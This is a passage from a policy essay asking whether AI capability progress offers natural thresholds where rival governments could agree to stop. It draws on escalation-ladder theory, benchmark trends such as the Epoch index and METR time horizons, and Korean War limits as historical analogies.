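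Small steps also invite salami tactics. If only a "significantly" better model has to wait before it is used, a developer could build ten slightly better ones in a row and use each immediately to help build the next. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that went through the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Ten improvements of 3 per cent compound to 34 per cent, which is much harder to call insignificant. Someone would still have to decide what counted as significant, and a developer could stop just short of that threshold.

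Some politicians think this approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a ban or a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Casar's phrase has the advantage of being all-or-nothing, but it would need a definition, and people who want to ban AGI have struggled with the same kind of definition.

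### Ten rungs against two

More rungs give rivals more places to stop, but also more opportunities to misunderstand each other. Suppose there are ten levels of hostile action, from spying at level 1 to open attack at level 10, and each government may misjudge the other's last move by one level. With only two rungs, at levels 1 and 10, a government that thinks it sees a 2 knows the move was really a 1. With all ten rungs, it can't correct the mistake, because the other side might have chosen 2.

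The table shows the worst case. One government starts at level 1, and each then tries only to match the other's actions but always reads them as one level higher than they were.

| Levels in use | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | Both stay at level 1 |
| 1 to 10 | The ninth response is an open attack |
| 1 to 5, then 9 and 10 | The fourth response reaches level 5, and they stay there |

On the ten-rung ladder, two governments that wanted only to keep level have ended up at war. Frightened people usually err in one direction, so their mistakes don't tend to cancel out as they would if people were as likely to read too low as too high. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises Kahn's generation for relying on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Kahn thought everyone would instead become extraordinarily cautious at that point, at least between well-prepared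 governments.

The comparison depends on restraint as well as misreading. The ten-rung ladder has nine steps, and someone may stop before any of them. If the chance of stopping is 20 per cent each time, the conflict reaches the top only 13 per cent of the time. The two-rung ladder has one step, so with the same chance of stopping, the conflict would reach the top 80 per cent of the time. But leaders are surely more reluctant to go straight from spying to open attack than to go up one level. If they had a 90 per cent chance of stopping before the big step, the conflict would reach the top 10 per cent of the time, making the two-rung ladder slightly safer. So extra rungs help only if they don't make each step too easy to take.

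The two-rung ladder fails differently if the rival cheats, because the victim of a level 4 action must either ignore it or reply with an open attack. Salami tactics depend on this choice, which is the best reason for having intermediate responses. A victim that can respond at level 4 doesn't have to choose between giving way and going to war. In the model in *Salami Tactics*, retaliation is more likely to be worthwhile when the victim loses less by retaliating. But a response that carries little loss for the victim may also do little harm to the rival, and the victim can use salami tactics too, by raising its sabotage a little at a time.

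The third ladder in the table is closest to Kahn's. It has several small rungs at the bottom, where leaders can respond in proportion, and a wide gap before the most dangerous ones. A mistake of one level can't carry anyone across the gap. But that protection depends on both governments knowing that neither will use levels 6 to 8. If one of them thinks the other might choose 6, it can no longer rely on the gap to correct its mistakes.

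### Whether both sides have the same ladder

Rob Tow's essay *What Kahn Got Wrong* (2026) argues that Kahn assumed opponents were similar enough to read each other's signals the same way. Even allies can disagree about where an act belongs on Kahn's escalation ladder. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* describes American proposals for a no-fly zone over Ukraine in 2022. Supporters presented it as a low-risk humanitarian mission, while NATO leaders thought it would expose their forces to enemy fire in ways that would be hard to control.

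The war in Ukraine also didn't follow Kahn's order. In October 2022, after months of large-scale conventional fighting (rung 12), Russia annexed Ukrainian territory, which Georgetown Security Studies Review counts as a declaration of limited war (rung 14). But the two governments broke off relations (rung 10) only on the day of the invasion, and the war skipped a few rungs. The ladder is still useful, according to the article, because Kahn told analysts to adapt it to each conflict. That flexibility helps someone explaining a war afterwards more than a leader who has to guess the enemy's next move.

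Rivals may also have different steps of escalation available to them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The United States might then expect a gradual series of warnings that such a government had no way to give.

Graduated restraint has the same difficulty, because developers lack a common scale. On the same day that Amodei published his proposals, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested "successive capability thresholds", at each of which developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. The first would require them to show that they could monitor their models. OpenAI gave no numbers but wanted to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with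 a perplexity of 10 predicts the next piece of text as well as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its own internal code. Comparison is difficult partly because developers cut text into different pieces. If a model with a perplexity of 3 predicted two of its pieces at once, its perplexity would be 9, though its ability would be the same. Companies could correct for this, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen. Even then, two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well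 they reason.

OpenAI said it wanted common standards because it had paused work on its best models in September, at a real sacrifice, without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful. A standard shared by American companies would reduce that sacrifice. It would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei's plan doesn't try to include them. He wants to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China so that American companies stay far enough ahead to be able to slow down. China would then have little reason to treat the American thresholds as a limit that both sides had accepted.

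But governments can learn to use a ladder. Kahn used to ask audiences what an American president should do if a Soviet attack destroyed New York. In 1965 the overwhelming majority suggested calling Moscow on the hotline. He thought five years earlier most people, including experts, would have chosen a large counterattack without contacting the Soviet government. He credited the change to books, films and public debate about how leaders might control such a crisis. His audiences were American and his account is informal, but it suggests expectations about escalation can change within a few years.

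For MAIM, some of that debate would have to be about acts that governments normally deny. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. A Chinese and an American diplomat could discuss whether a missile strike on a data centre would mean war, but they would find it much harder to discuss which acts of secret sabotage each side should tolerate, since neither could easily admit to planning any.

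## Whether AI progress is continuous

A government could defend a line more easily if AI capability jumped at that point. MIRI expects capability to rise smoothly, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect a sharp acceleration once AI systems do the research alone. Either view is hard to check against the record, partly because people use "continuous" to describe three different things: the resources that go into AI, models' test scores, and AI's effects on the world.

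### Resources, scores and effects

Computing resources have grown fast but fairly steadily. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from a factor of about six in 2023. A government that tracked chip shipments since 2024 would have seen no obvious place to draw a line.

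Test scores may not rise as steadily as the number of chips. A developer that adds chips at a constant rate may still find a training method that makes its next model much better, or discover that the model can do something earlier models could not.

A model's effects can change abruptly even when its scores improve gradually. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Such an attack is useful only until people update their software. If they take 20 days to update, reducing the time a model needs to build the attack from 21 days to 19 makes it a threat, though it is hardly more capable than before.

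Real-world effects can also lag behind test scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not released as much detail.

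Test scores matter most for a firebreak. Effects are easier for everyone to see, but a government that waits for them may act too late.

### What the broadest measures show

Epoch AI explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines at least four test results for each model, drawn from more than three dozen tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

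| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, according to Epoch AI, which warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

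Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether a straight line best describes progress on four measures of AI capability. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including one that rises to infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following months. On three measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which uses programming problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest, so AI in general may have sped up less.

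Fable 5.2 may be the start of another acceleration. It scored 5 points more than Astra about two months later, whereas the trend would have added 2 to 3. But Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point", and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a leading model in mid-2026 was about 6 points wide.

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and times them, then has the system attempt each task several times. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

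*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. That is very fast but still continuous, because each model's horizon is a modest multiple of the last one's.

Opus 4.6 looked like an exception because its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

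METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

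METR's time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, so METR's chart probably overstates the improvement between them.

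### Jumps on single tests

Some individual tests do show large jumps. ARC-AGI-3 asks an AI system to work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games. The best AI score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 30 per cent in July, with Claude Opus 5, and 62.7 per cent in September, with GPT-6 Astra. These scores come from a standard setup that treats all models alike. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

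Models improved almost as quickly at mathematics. In July 2025, when Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, though on a corrected and slightly smaller set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that models were doing better on its hacking tasks than expected from the earlier trend.

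Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 scored 30 per cent, but the gap between them was ordinary on the broader Epoch index. Their scores there were 155.0 and 161.6, a rise of 6.6 points in five and a half months, which almost exactly matches the trend of 14 points a year. Opus 5 didn't set a record on the index, since Fable 5 had scored 162.5 six weeks earlier.

Astra's gains were uneven too. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject shortly after the model's release. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Overall it led by 2 points, 166 to 164. (Epoch later revised Astra's overall score to 169.)

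The pattern had already appeared in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which jumped ahead on METR's chart and alarmed many people who follow AI. Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off the trend on the Epoch index, and that METR's chart looked less dramatic when the required success rate was 80 per cent. Marcus has long been sceptical of claims about rapid progress, but the comparison doesn't depend on his wider views.

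One company's progress can look like a jump or a slope depending on which models the observer knows about. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have claimed a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. In an informal LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted the chart and thought that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. A rival government would normally know only about the released models, so it might see a jump where the developer saw a slope.

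New records are also too frequent for any one of them to stand out. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year. Since it lost the lead in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The gains from one leader to the next have also become smaller.

### How smooth progress produces a jump

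Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, it completes the task 0.6 per cent of the time. At 0.99 it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.999 it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Tests of single steps would therefore show only a small improvement in an already high score, even as the model went from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it.

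The table follows a model whose chance of a mistake at each step starts at 5 per cent and halves every four months. The last three columns show how often it completes tasks of different lengths.

| Month | Mistakes per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% | Under 0.01% |
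| 12 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 98% | 86% | 21% |

This model improves steadily. The length of task that it completes half the time doubles every four months, from about 14 steps to about 440, much like METR's horizons. Yet its score on the 100-step test leaps during the first year, while its score on the 10-step test levels off and its score on the 1,000-step test stays near zero.

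Danger could therefore rise abruptly even if capability improves continuously. If a cyberattack needed 100 correct steps, a model could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding in little more than a year. But an attack with 1,000 steps would become practical much later, so a government could not use one date for both.

Real models don't behave quite like this. They can notice and correct a mistake, but they may also make further mistakes because of earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues found the latter in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which they gave models the plan and the facts they needed and tested only how long they could carry on without error. METR also reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If failure were mainly bad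 luck spread evenly over many steps, most tasks of similar length would have mixed results. Evidently, the model often either can or can't do something that a particular task requires.

Smooth progress can also produce a jump in test scores if the problems are all about equally hard. A model that improves gradually will fail nearly all of them until it reaches their level, and soon afterwards it will solve most of them. On a test with problems of widely varying difficulty, the same improvement would show up as a slow rise. People who design tests for frontier models choose problems that current models can't solve, so scores tend to start near zero and then climb steeply.

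### The argument over emergence

Researchers argued about such jumps before reasoning models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3, for instance, could hardly do simple arithmetic, but performance rose sharply once the training computation passed roughly 2 × 10²² operations. This suggested that a slightly larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

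Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers marked the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right 3 per cent of the time. A model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right 59 per cent of the time. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly when researchers mark only the whole answer, but improves steadily when they give credit for each digit.

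Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for nearly correct answers, and the sudden jumps largely disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct multiple-choice option most likely. They also made ordinary image-recognition models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable measure. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much of the apparent emergence this explained.

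The jumps still matter despite this reply, because someone who wants a working cyberweapon gains little from one that is 90 per cent correct. But the reply does suggest that developers could often see an ability coming if they used a more sensitive measure.

Later work has found some jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general ability to predict text passed a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small models many times, changing only the random numbers used at the start. On some tasks the models split into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The chance of learning it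 rose gradually with model size, even though each model either succeeded or failed. Two companies with equally large models might therefore get quite different results. Small experimental models may be a poor guide to frontier ones, but a real jump in a single ability remains possible.

### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies give a rough idea of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, studied nearly forty historical trends and published its findings in 2020. It measured each jump by how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Jumps this large are probably rarer in general than in this sample, because the researchers looked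 for trends where they or others suspected a jump.

AI Impacts counts nuclear weapons as a discontinuity because of the energy they release for their weight. Chemists had increased this figure only a few-fold over many centuries. The Nagasaki bomb released as much energy as about 4,000 times its weight in TNT, a gain that would have taken thousands of years at the old rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar, though its evidence for this was weak. Destroying a city was not new either, since American bombers had killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

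By the same measure, reasoning models were a small jump. On 11 December 2024, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which held the record among non-reasoning models on the Epoch index, at 135.2. OpenAI's o1 came out six days later and scored 142.7. At 6 points a year, the difference is about 15 months of progress.

The energy a weapon released for its weight jumped with nuclear weapons because the bomb used a different physical process, which both sides could identify without measuring anything. The nuclear case therefore doesn't show that a jump on one measure is enough for a firebreak. AI has many tests, and scores on them jumped at different times. A government that wanted a line where ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped would have to explain why its rival should care more about puzzle games than about Tier 4 mathematics, where the jump came at a different time. A jump on a single test is more like one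 of the many crossroads on Schelling's map than the only house, so it makes a weak focal point if the other tests show nothing unusual.

### What would count as a natural break

A natural break should appear on many unrelated tests at once, including some that companies had not trained their models to pass. It should still appear when the tests give partial credit, and it should be large compared with ordinary progress. On the Epoch index, a rise of 40 points between one leading model and the next would equal almost three years of progress at the recent rate. Fully automated AI research is the best candidate for causing such a break.

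The gap would also have to stay empty, as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons has. Even the Davy Crockett, at its lowest setting, released hundreds of times as much energy for its weight as MOAB, and after eighty years nobody has deployed an explosive in between. But the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o1 filled up in less than three months. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini had already scored 136.6 three months before o1. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, had scored 139.7, OpenAI's o3-mini 141.5, and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, 137.6.

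AI developers can usually fill such gaps on purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also released two cheaper versions that scored 146 and 141. A company that can train a very capable model can normally train a weaker one by using less computation, whereas a weapons designer can't build a bomb halfway between chemical and nuclear. A gap would last only if models of any size either had an ability fully or lacked it entirely. Governments would also need time to see whether anyone could build something in between, and they might not have that time if the model above the gap was already dangerous.

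## Whether an arbitrary line can hold: the Korean War

Even if AI progress offers no natural break, two governments might still choose a point and stop there. The Korean War tested several such lines, including one that two American officers had chosen from a map. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. A United Nations force led by the United States fought the North Koreans and, from October, a Chinese army as well, until an armistice in July 1953. The fighting was as intense as in the campaigns of the world wars, yet neither side used all the force available to it.

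Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts a chapter of *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling listed the restraints. The Americans did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. Their enemies did not attack bases in Japan, and they attacked American ships at sea only with guns on shore. They also did not bomb South Korea, where the port of Pusan was vital to the UN army. The list slightly overstates this last restraint, since North Korean biplanes made small night raids on airfields around Seoul, but the South faced nothing like a full air campaign.

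### What marked each line

| Limit | What marked it | Physical basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No American bombing across the Yalu | A river and a national border | An obstacle to troops but not to aircraft | Held as policy, though some pilots broke it |
| No armies across the 38th parallel | A line of latitude | None | Failed twice in 1950 |
| No nuclear weapons | A category of weapon | A different source of energy | Held |
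| No attacks on bases in Japan | The sea and a national border | An obstacle to troops but not to aircraft | Held |
| No attacks on ships at sea | The coast, since guns on land could fire | The water's edge | Mostly held |
| No bombing of Pusan and the South | The front line | The armies themselves | Mostly held |

Jets could cross the Yalu in seconds, though it could slow an army. American bombers stopped there because China began on the far bank. Schelling called a border that follows a river "doubly distinctive", and Washington was careful to respect this one. When General MacArthur, the UN commander, wanted to destroy the Yalu bridges in November 1950, his superiors let him bomb only the Korean ends. They also asked six allies whether pilots might chase attacking aircraft into China for two or three minutes, but dropped the idea when the allies objected. A ban on all crossings was simpler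 than a time limit, because a pilot who stayed too long could claim to have misjudged the time.

Soviet, Chinese and North Korean fighters took advantage of the rule. An American who monitored their radio traffic recalls in *American Heritage* that they would dash across the river from bases he knew were off limits to American bombing. This frustrated American pilots, and some crossed it too. According to RealClearHistory's *Korean War's Ghost Pilots and Mystery Planes* (2012), they sometimes destroyed their gun-camera film to hide the crossings. The official limit survived these breaches, perhaps partly because the pilots kept them secret.

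Some of the apparent restraint on the Communist side was weakness. An American intelligence estimate of July 1952, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, judged that the Chinese navy was not an effective fighting force and that North Korea had lost most of its own navy early in the war. Their failure to attack American warships by sea is therefore little evidence of restraint. But the Chinese air force had about 1,300 jet fighters, as well as bombers that could reach South Korea and the waters around it, and could have done much more than it did. Even in the air, UN bombing helped enforce the limit, because only two of North Korea's roughly 33 airfields were ready for jets. Both were close to the Yalu, so bombers heading far south would have had to go without jet escorts.

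### A line of latitude

The 38th parallel had no physical basis and cut across rivers, roads and railways. In August 1945, two American colonels chose it in about half an hour to divide the zones in which Soviet and American forces would accept Japan's surrender. Schelling defended such lines by saying that "they are on everybody's map".

The 38th parallel did not stop the North Korean army in June 1950, and it limited the American response only briefly. On 27 June, according to a U.S. Air Force chronology, MacArthur ordered air attacks on North Korean units south of the parallel, but within days his aircraft were bombing the North as well.

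The North Korean army was collapsing by the time South Korean troops crossed the parallel on 1 October. American troops followed about a week later. In between, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called in the Indian ambassador in the middle of the night and told him that China would intervene if the Americans crossed, though not if only the South Koreans did. Many officials in Washington thought Zhou was bluffing, and American intelligence judged a full-scale Chinese intervention improbable that year. Chinese troops entered Korea in force on 19 October and soon drove the UN army back south.

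Both governments knew exactly where the parallel was, but that didn't make it hold, because they had different rules about it. China objected to American troops crossing it, but not to South Korean troops doing so. Washington thought that North Korea had cancelled the line by invading. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that troops could not be expected to march up to a "surveyor's line" and stop. The line depended on the Americans stopping there, and they neither accepted it as a stopping place nor believed China's threat.

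The parallel may not have mattered most to China, though. Schelling saw no single incident that had released the Chinese from an obligation to stay out, and thought they intervened mainly to prevent the Americans from conquering all of Korea. Brodie similarly wrote that the Americans had underestimated China's readiness to act as UN forces approached the Yalu. If this is right, the Americans might have kept China out by stopping somewhere between the parallel and the Yalu. Schelling thought Korea's narrow waist would have been a good place for this, because an army that advanced to it would not have seemed bound to go further.

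By the middle of 1951 the front had settled near the parallel, which Schelling took to be a powerful focus for a stalemate. The armistice talks give his view less support. The Communist negotiators asked for the parallel, but the UN side refused because its troops held better defensive ground north of it. In November 1951 the two sides agreed to use the line where their armies stood. The final line runs north of the parallel in the east and south of it in the west. Each army pulled back two kilometres from it, creating an artificial gap where anyone who enters is easy to notice.

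The parallel failed to hold in June 1950 and again in October, each time when one side expected to win the whole country. The later line held after both sides had tried to win the country and failed. According to the 1952 estimate, the Communists could not drive the UN out of Korea without a major Soviet effort, and Moscow would not make one because it would risk world war. It is hard to say how much the line itself mattered, since neither army had much prospect of an easy victory beyond it.

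### Why nobody used nuclear weapons

Schelling thought Korea set the decisive precedent for not using nuclear weapons. He even argued that if Washington had wanted to be free to use them in later wars, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even with no military need, so that people would stop regarding them as special.

Brodie attributed most of the restraint to circumstances. The United States had few bombs, and officials underestimated what they could do to targets such as bridges. The Pentagon and the administration also believed the invasion was a feint to be followed by a Soviet attack in Europe, so they wanted to save the bombs. Allies, especially Britain, objected too. Brodie thought that, of these reasons, only the allies' objections could apply again. If he was right, strategists have credited a line with restraint that was largely due to a shortage of bombs.

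Declassified American figures suggest that the shortage did not last. The stockpile grew from about 300 nuclear weapons at the end of 1950 to nearly 1,200 at the end of 1953. Scarcity therefore better explains why the United States did not use them in the first winter of the war than in the last.

Other records show that American leaders still regarded the question as open. In April 1951 Truman transferred nine atomic bombs to the air force, which sent bombers to Guam. That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff also gave their commander authority to strike air bases in China if the enemy launched a major air attack from there. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council agreed that if the United States had to expand the war, its plan would include atomic weapons. The armistice came two months later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have used them.

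Brodie and Schelling disagree less than they seem to. Brodie accepted that non-use also reflected a feeling that nuclear weapons were different and that using them would take a special decision. Schelling's claim about precedent does not depend on why Truman held back, because people can come to expect restraint even if it began for practical reasons. In his 2008 preface, Schelling counted five or six wars since Nagasaki in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. But a new line has no such record behind it, so Korea is weak evidence about whether one would hold. We can't tell whether the nuclear line would have stopped a president in 1950 who had plenty of bombs and thought they would work.

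The limit was also one-sided, because China had no nuclear weapons until 1964 and could not have retaliated with them. Washington had to worry instead about what the Soviet Union might do, particularly in Europe.

### The air war that both sides hid

From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jets from bases in China against American aircraft, although the Soviet Union was officially not fighting in Korea. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the pilots wore Chinese uniforms, but the Americans soon heard them speaking Russian over the radio. According to the 1952 estimate, there were signs that the Soviet role was large enough to amount to a "de facto air war" with the UN. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) cites a CIA report that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved.

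The US government kept the secret too. The head of the US Air Force publicly credited the enemy's air power to China, according to The Washington Times (2003). Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, later said that the public would have expected the government to act if it had known, and that officials did not want a bigger war. His remarks appear on the website Korean War Educator. Weathersby also thinks Truman wanted to avoid an outcry at home.

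The political scientist Austin Carson calls this "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). He argues that secrecy lets rivals exceed the limits of a war without creating public pressure to escalate. Carson's *Secret Wars* finds that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, so the secrecy mainly keeps the news from the public. The rival can also take the secrecy as a sign of restraint, because a government that hides its pilots presumably wants to keep the war small. American analysts understood this. One estimate in the State Department files predicted that if the United States took the war to China, Moscow would probably help with air defence but try to conceal its role to minimise the risk of an attack on the Soviet Union.

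Soviet pilots fought secretly in the air war under orders not to cross UN lines or fly over water, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *A U.S. Navy vs. Soviets Overwater Dogfight, 18 November 1952*. Such rules were meant to keep them from being captured, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. The American estimate of 1952 put the limit in much the same place. By that estimate, Moscow felt able to send more pilots over North Korea without serious risk, but would expect a grave risk of world war if it sent them over UN-held territory. The two governments had not negotiated this limit, and it is probably the best example from the war of rivals arriving at the same limit through conduct alone.

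Even this line did not hold perfectly. On 18 November 1952, seven Soviet jets from a base near Vladivostok flew out to attack American navy aircraft near their carriers, and the two sides fought over the sea. Neither government publicised the battle, and the war did not spread.

Schelling mentions in *Arms and Influence* that some people regarded direct combat between Soviet and American troops as an ultimate threshold, beyond which general war was inevitable. He was sceptical, and the air war supports his view, at least for pilots. It is less clear that secrecy kept the war limited. Nitze's explanation fits Carson's theory well, but both governments badly wanted to avoid a world war and might have done so even if newspapers had reported every battle.

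They did manage it after one mistake that became public. On 8 October 1950, two American jets strafed an airfield about 60 miles inside Soviet territory because of a navigational error. Washington expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage.

### What an AI line would need

The lines that held in Korea were mostly discrete, each side could see whether the other was keeping to them, and both sides feared a wider war. An agreed AI line could meet some of these conditions.

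The proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations on a training run is no more arbitrary than the 38th parallel, and a treaty could make it just as exact. But a general could see which side of the parallel an enemy division was on, whereas a foreign government would need inspectors or good spies to learn how many operations a data centre had performed. A limit on the number of chips outside monitored sites is closer to a line on a map, because chips are physical objects with a location. Governments could also copy the demilitarised zone by setting the limit well below the level they fear.

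A government that discovered a breach could follow Truman's example and keep quiet while it pressed its rival in private, which might let the rival back down without humiliation. This would be harder now. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators have made covert action much easier to expose, and an AI company's employees might also talk. Silence would also be riskier. The Soviet pilots fought for more than two years without deciding the war, but a forbidden training run produces a model that the developer can keep and copy. A government that kept quiet for a year might find that its rival had already built what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

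Fear of a wider war would help a line hold only if crossing the line didn't promise a way to win that war. American bombers could have destroyed the bases across the Yalu, but the Soviet Union could still have retaliated elsewhere. A government that expected superintelligence to disarm its rivals would have less reason to worry about retaliation. It would resemble North Korea in June 1950 or the United States that October, when each thought it could win everything by going further. The danger of losing control of the AI might still deter such a government, if its leaders took that danger seriously.

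A bigger difficulty with using Korea as a model is that the wartime limits restricted where the two sides fought and which weapons they used, but not how strong they became. According to the 1952 estimate, enemy ground forces in Korea had grown from 509,000 to 947,000 in a year, and the number of enemy jet fighters had more than doubled. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule against certain attacks, such as missile strikes on data centres in the other country. Such a strike would be discrete and visible, and both governments would fear what came next. A cap on training would require more, because each government would have to stop its own AI from improving.

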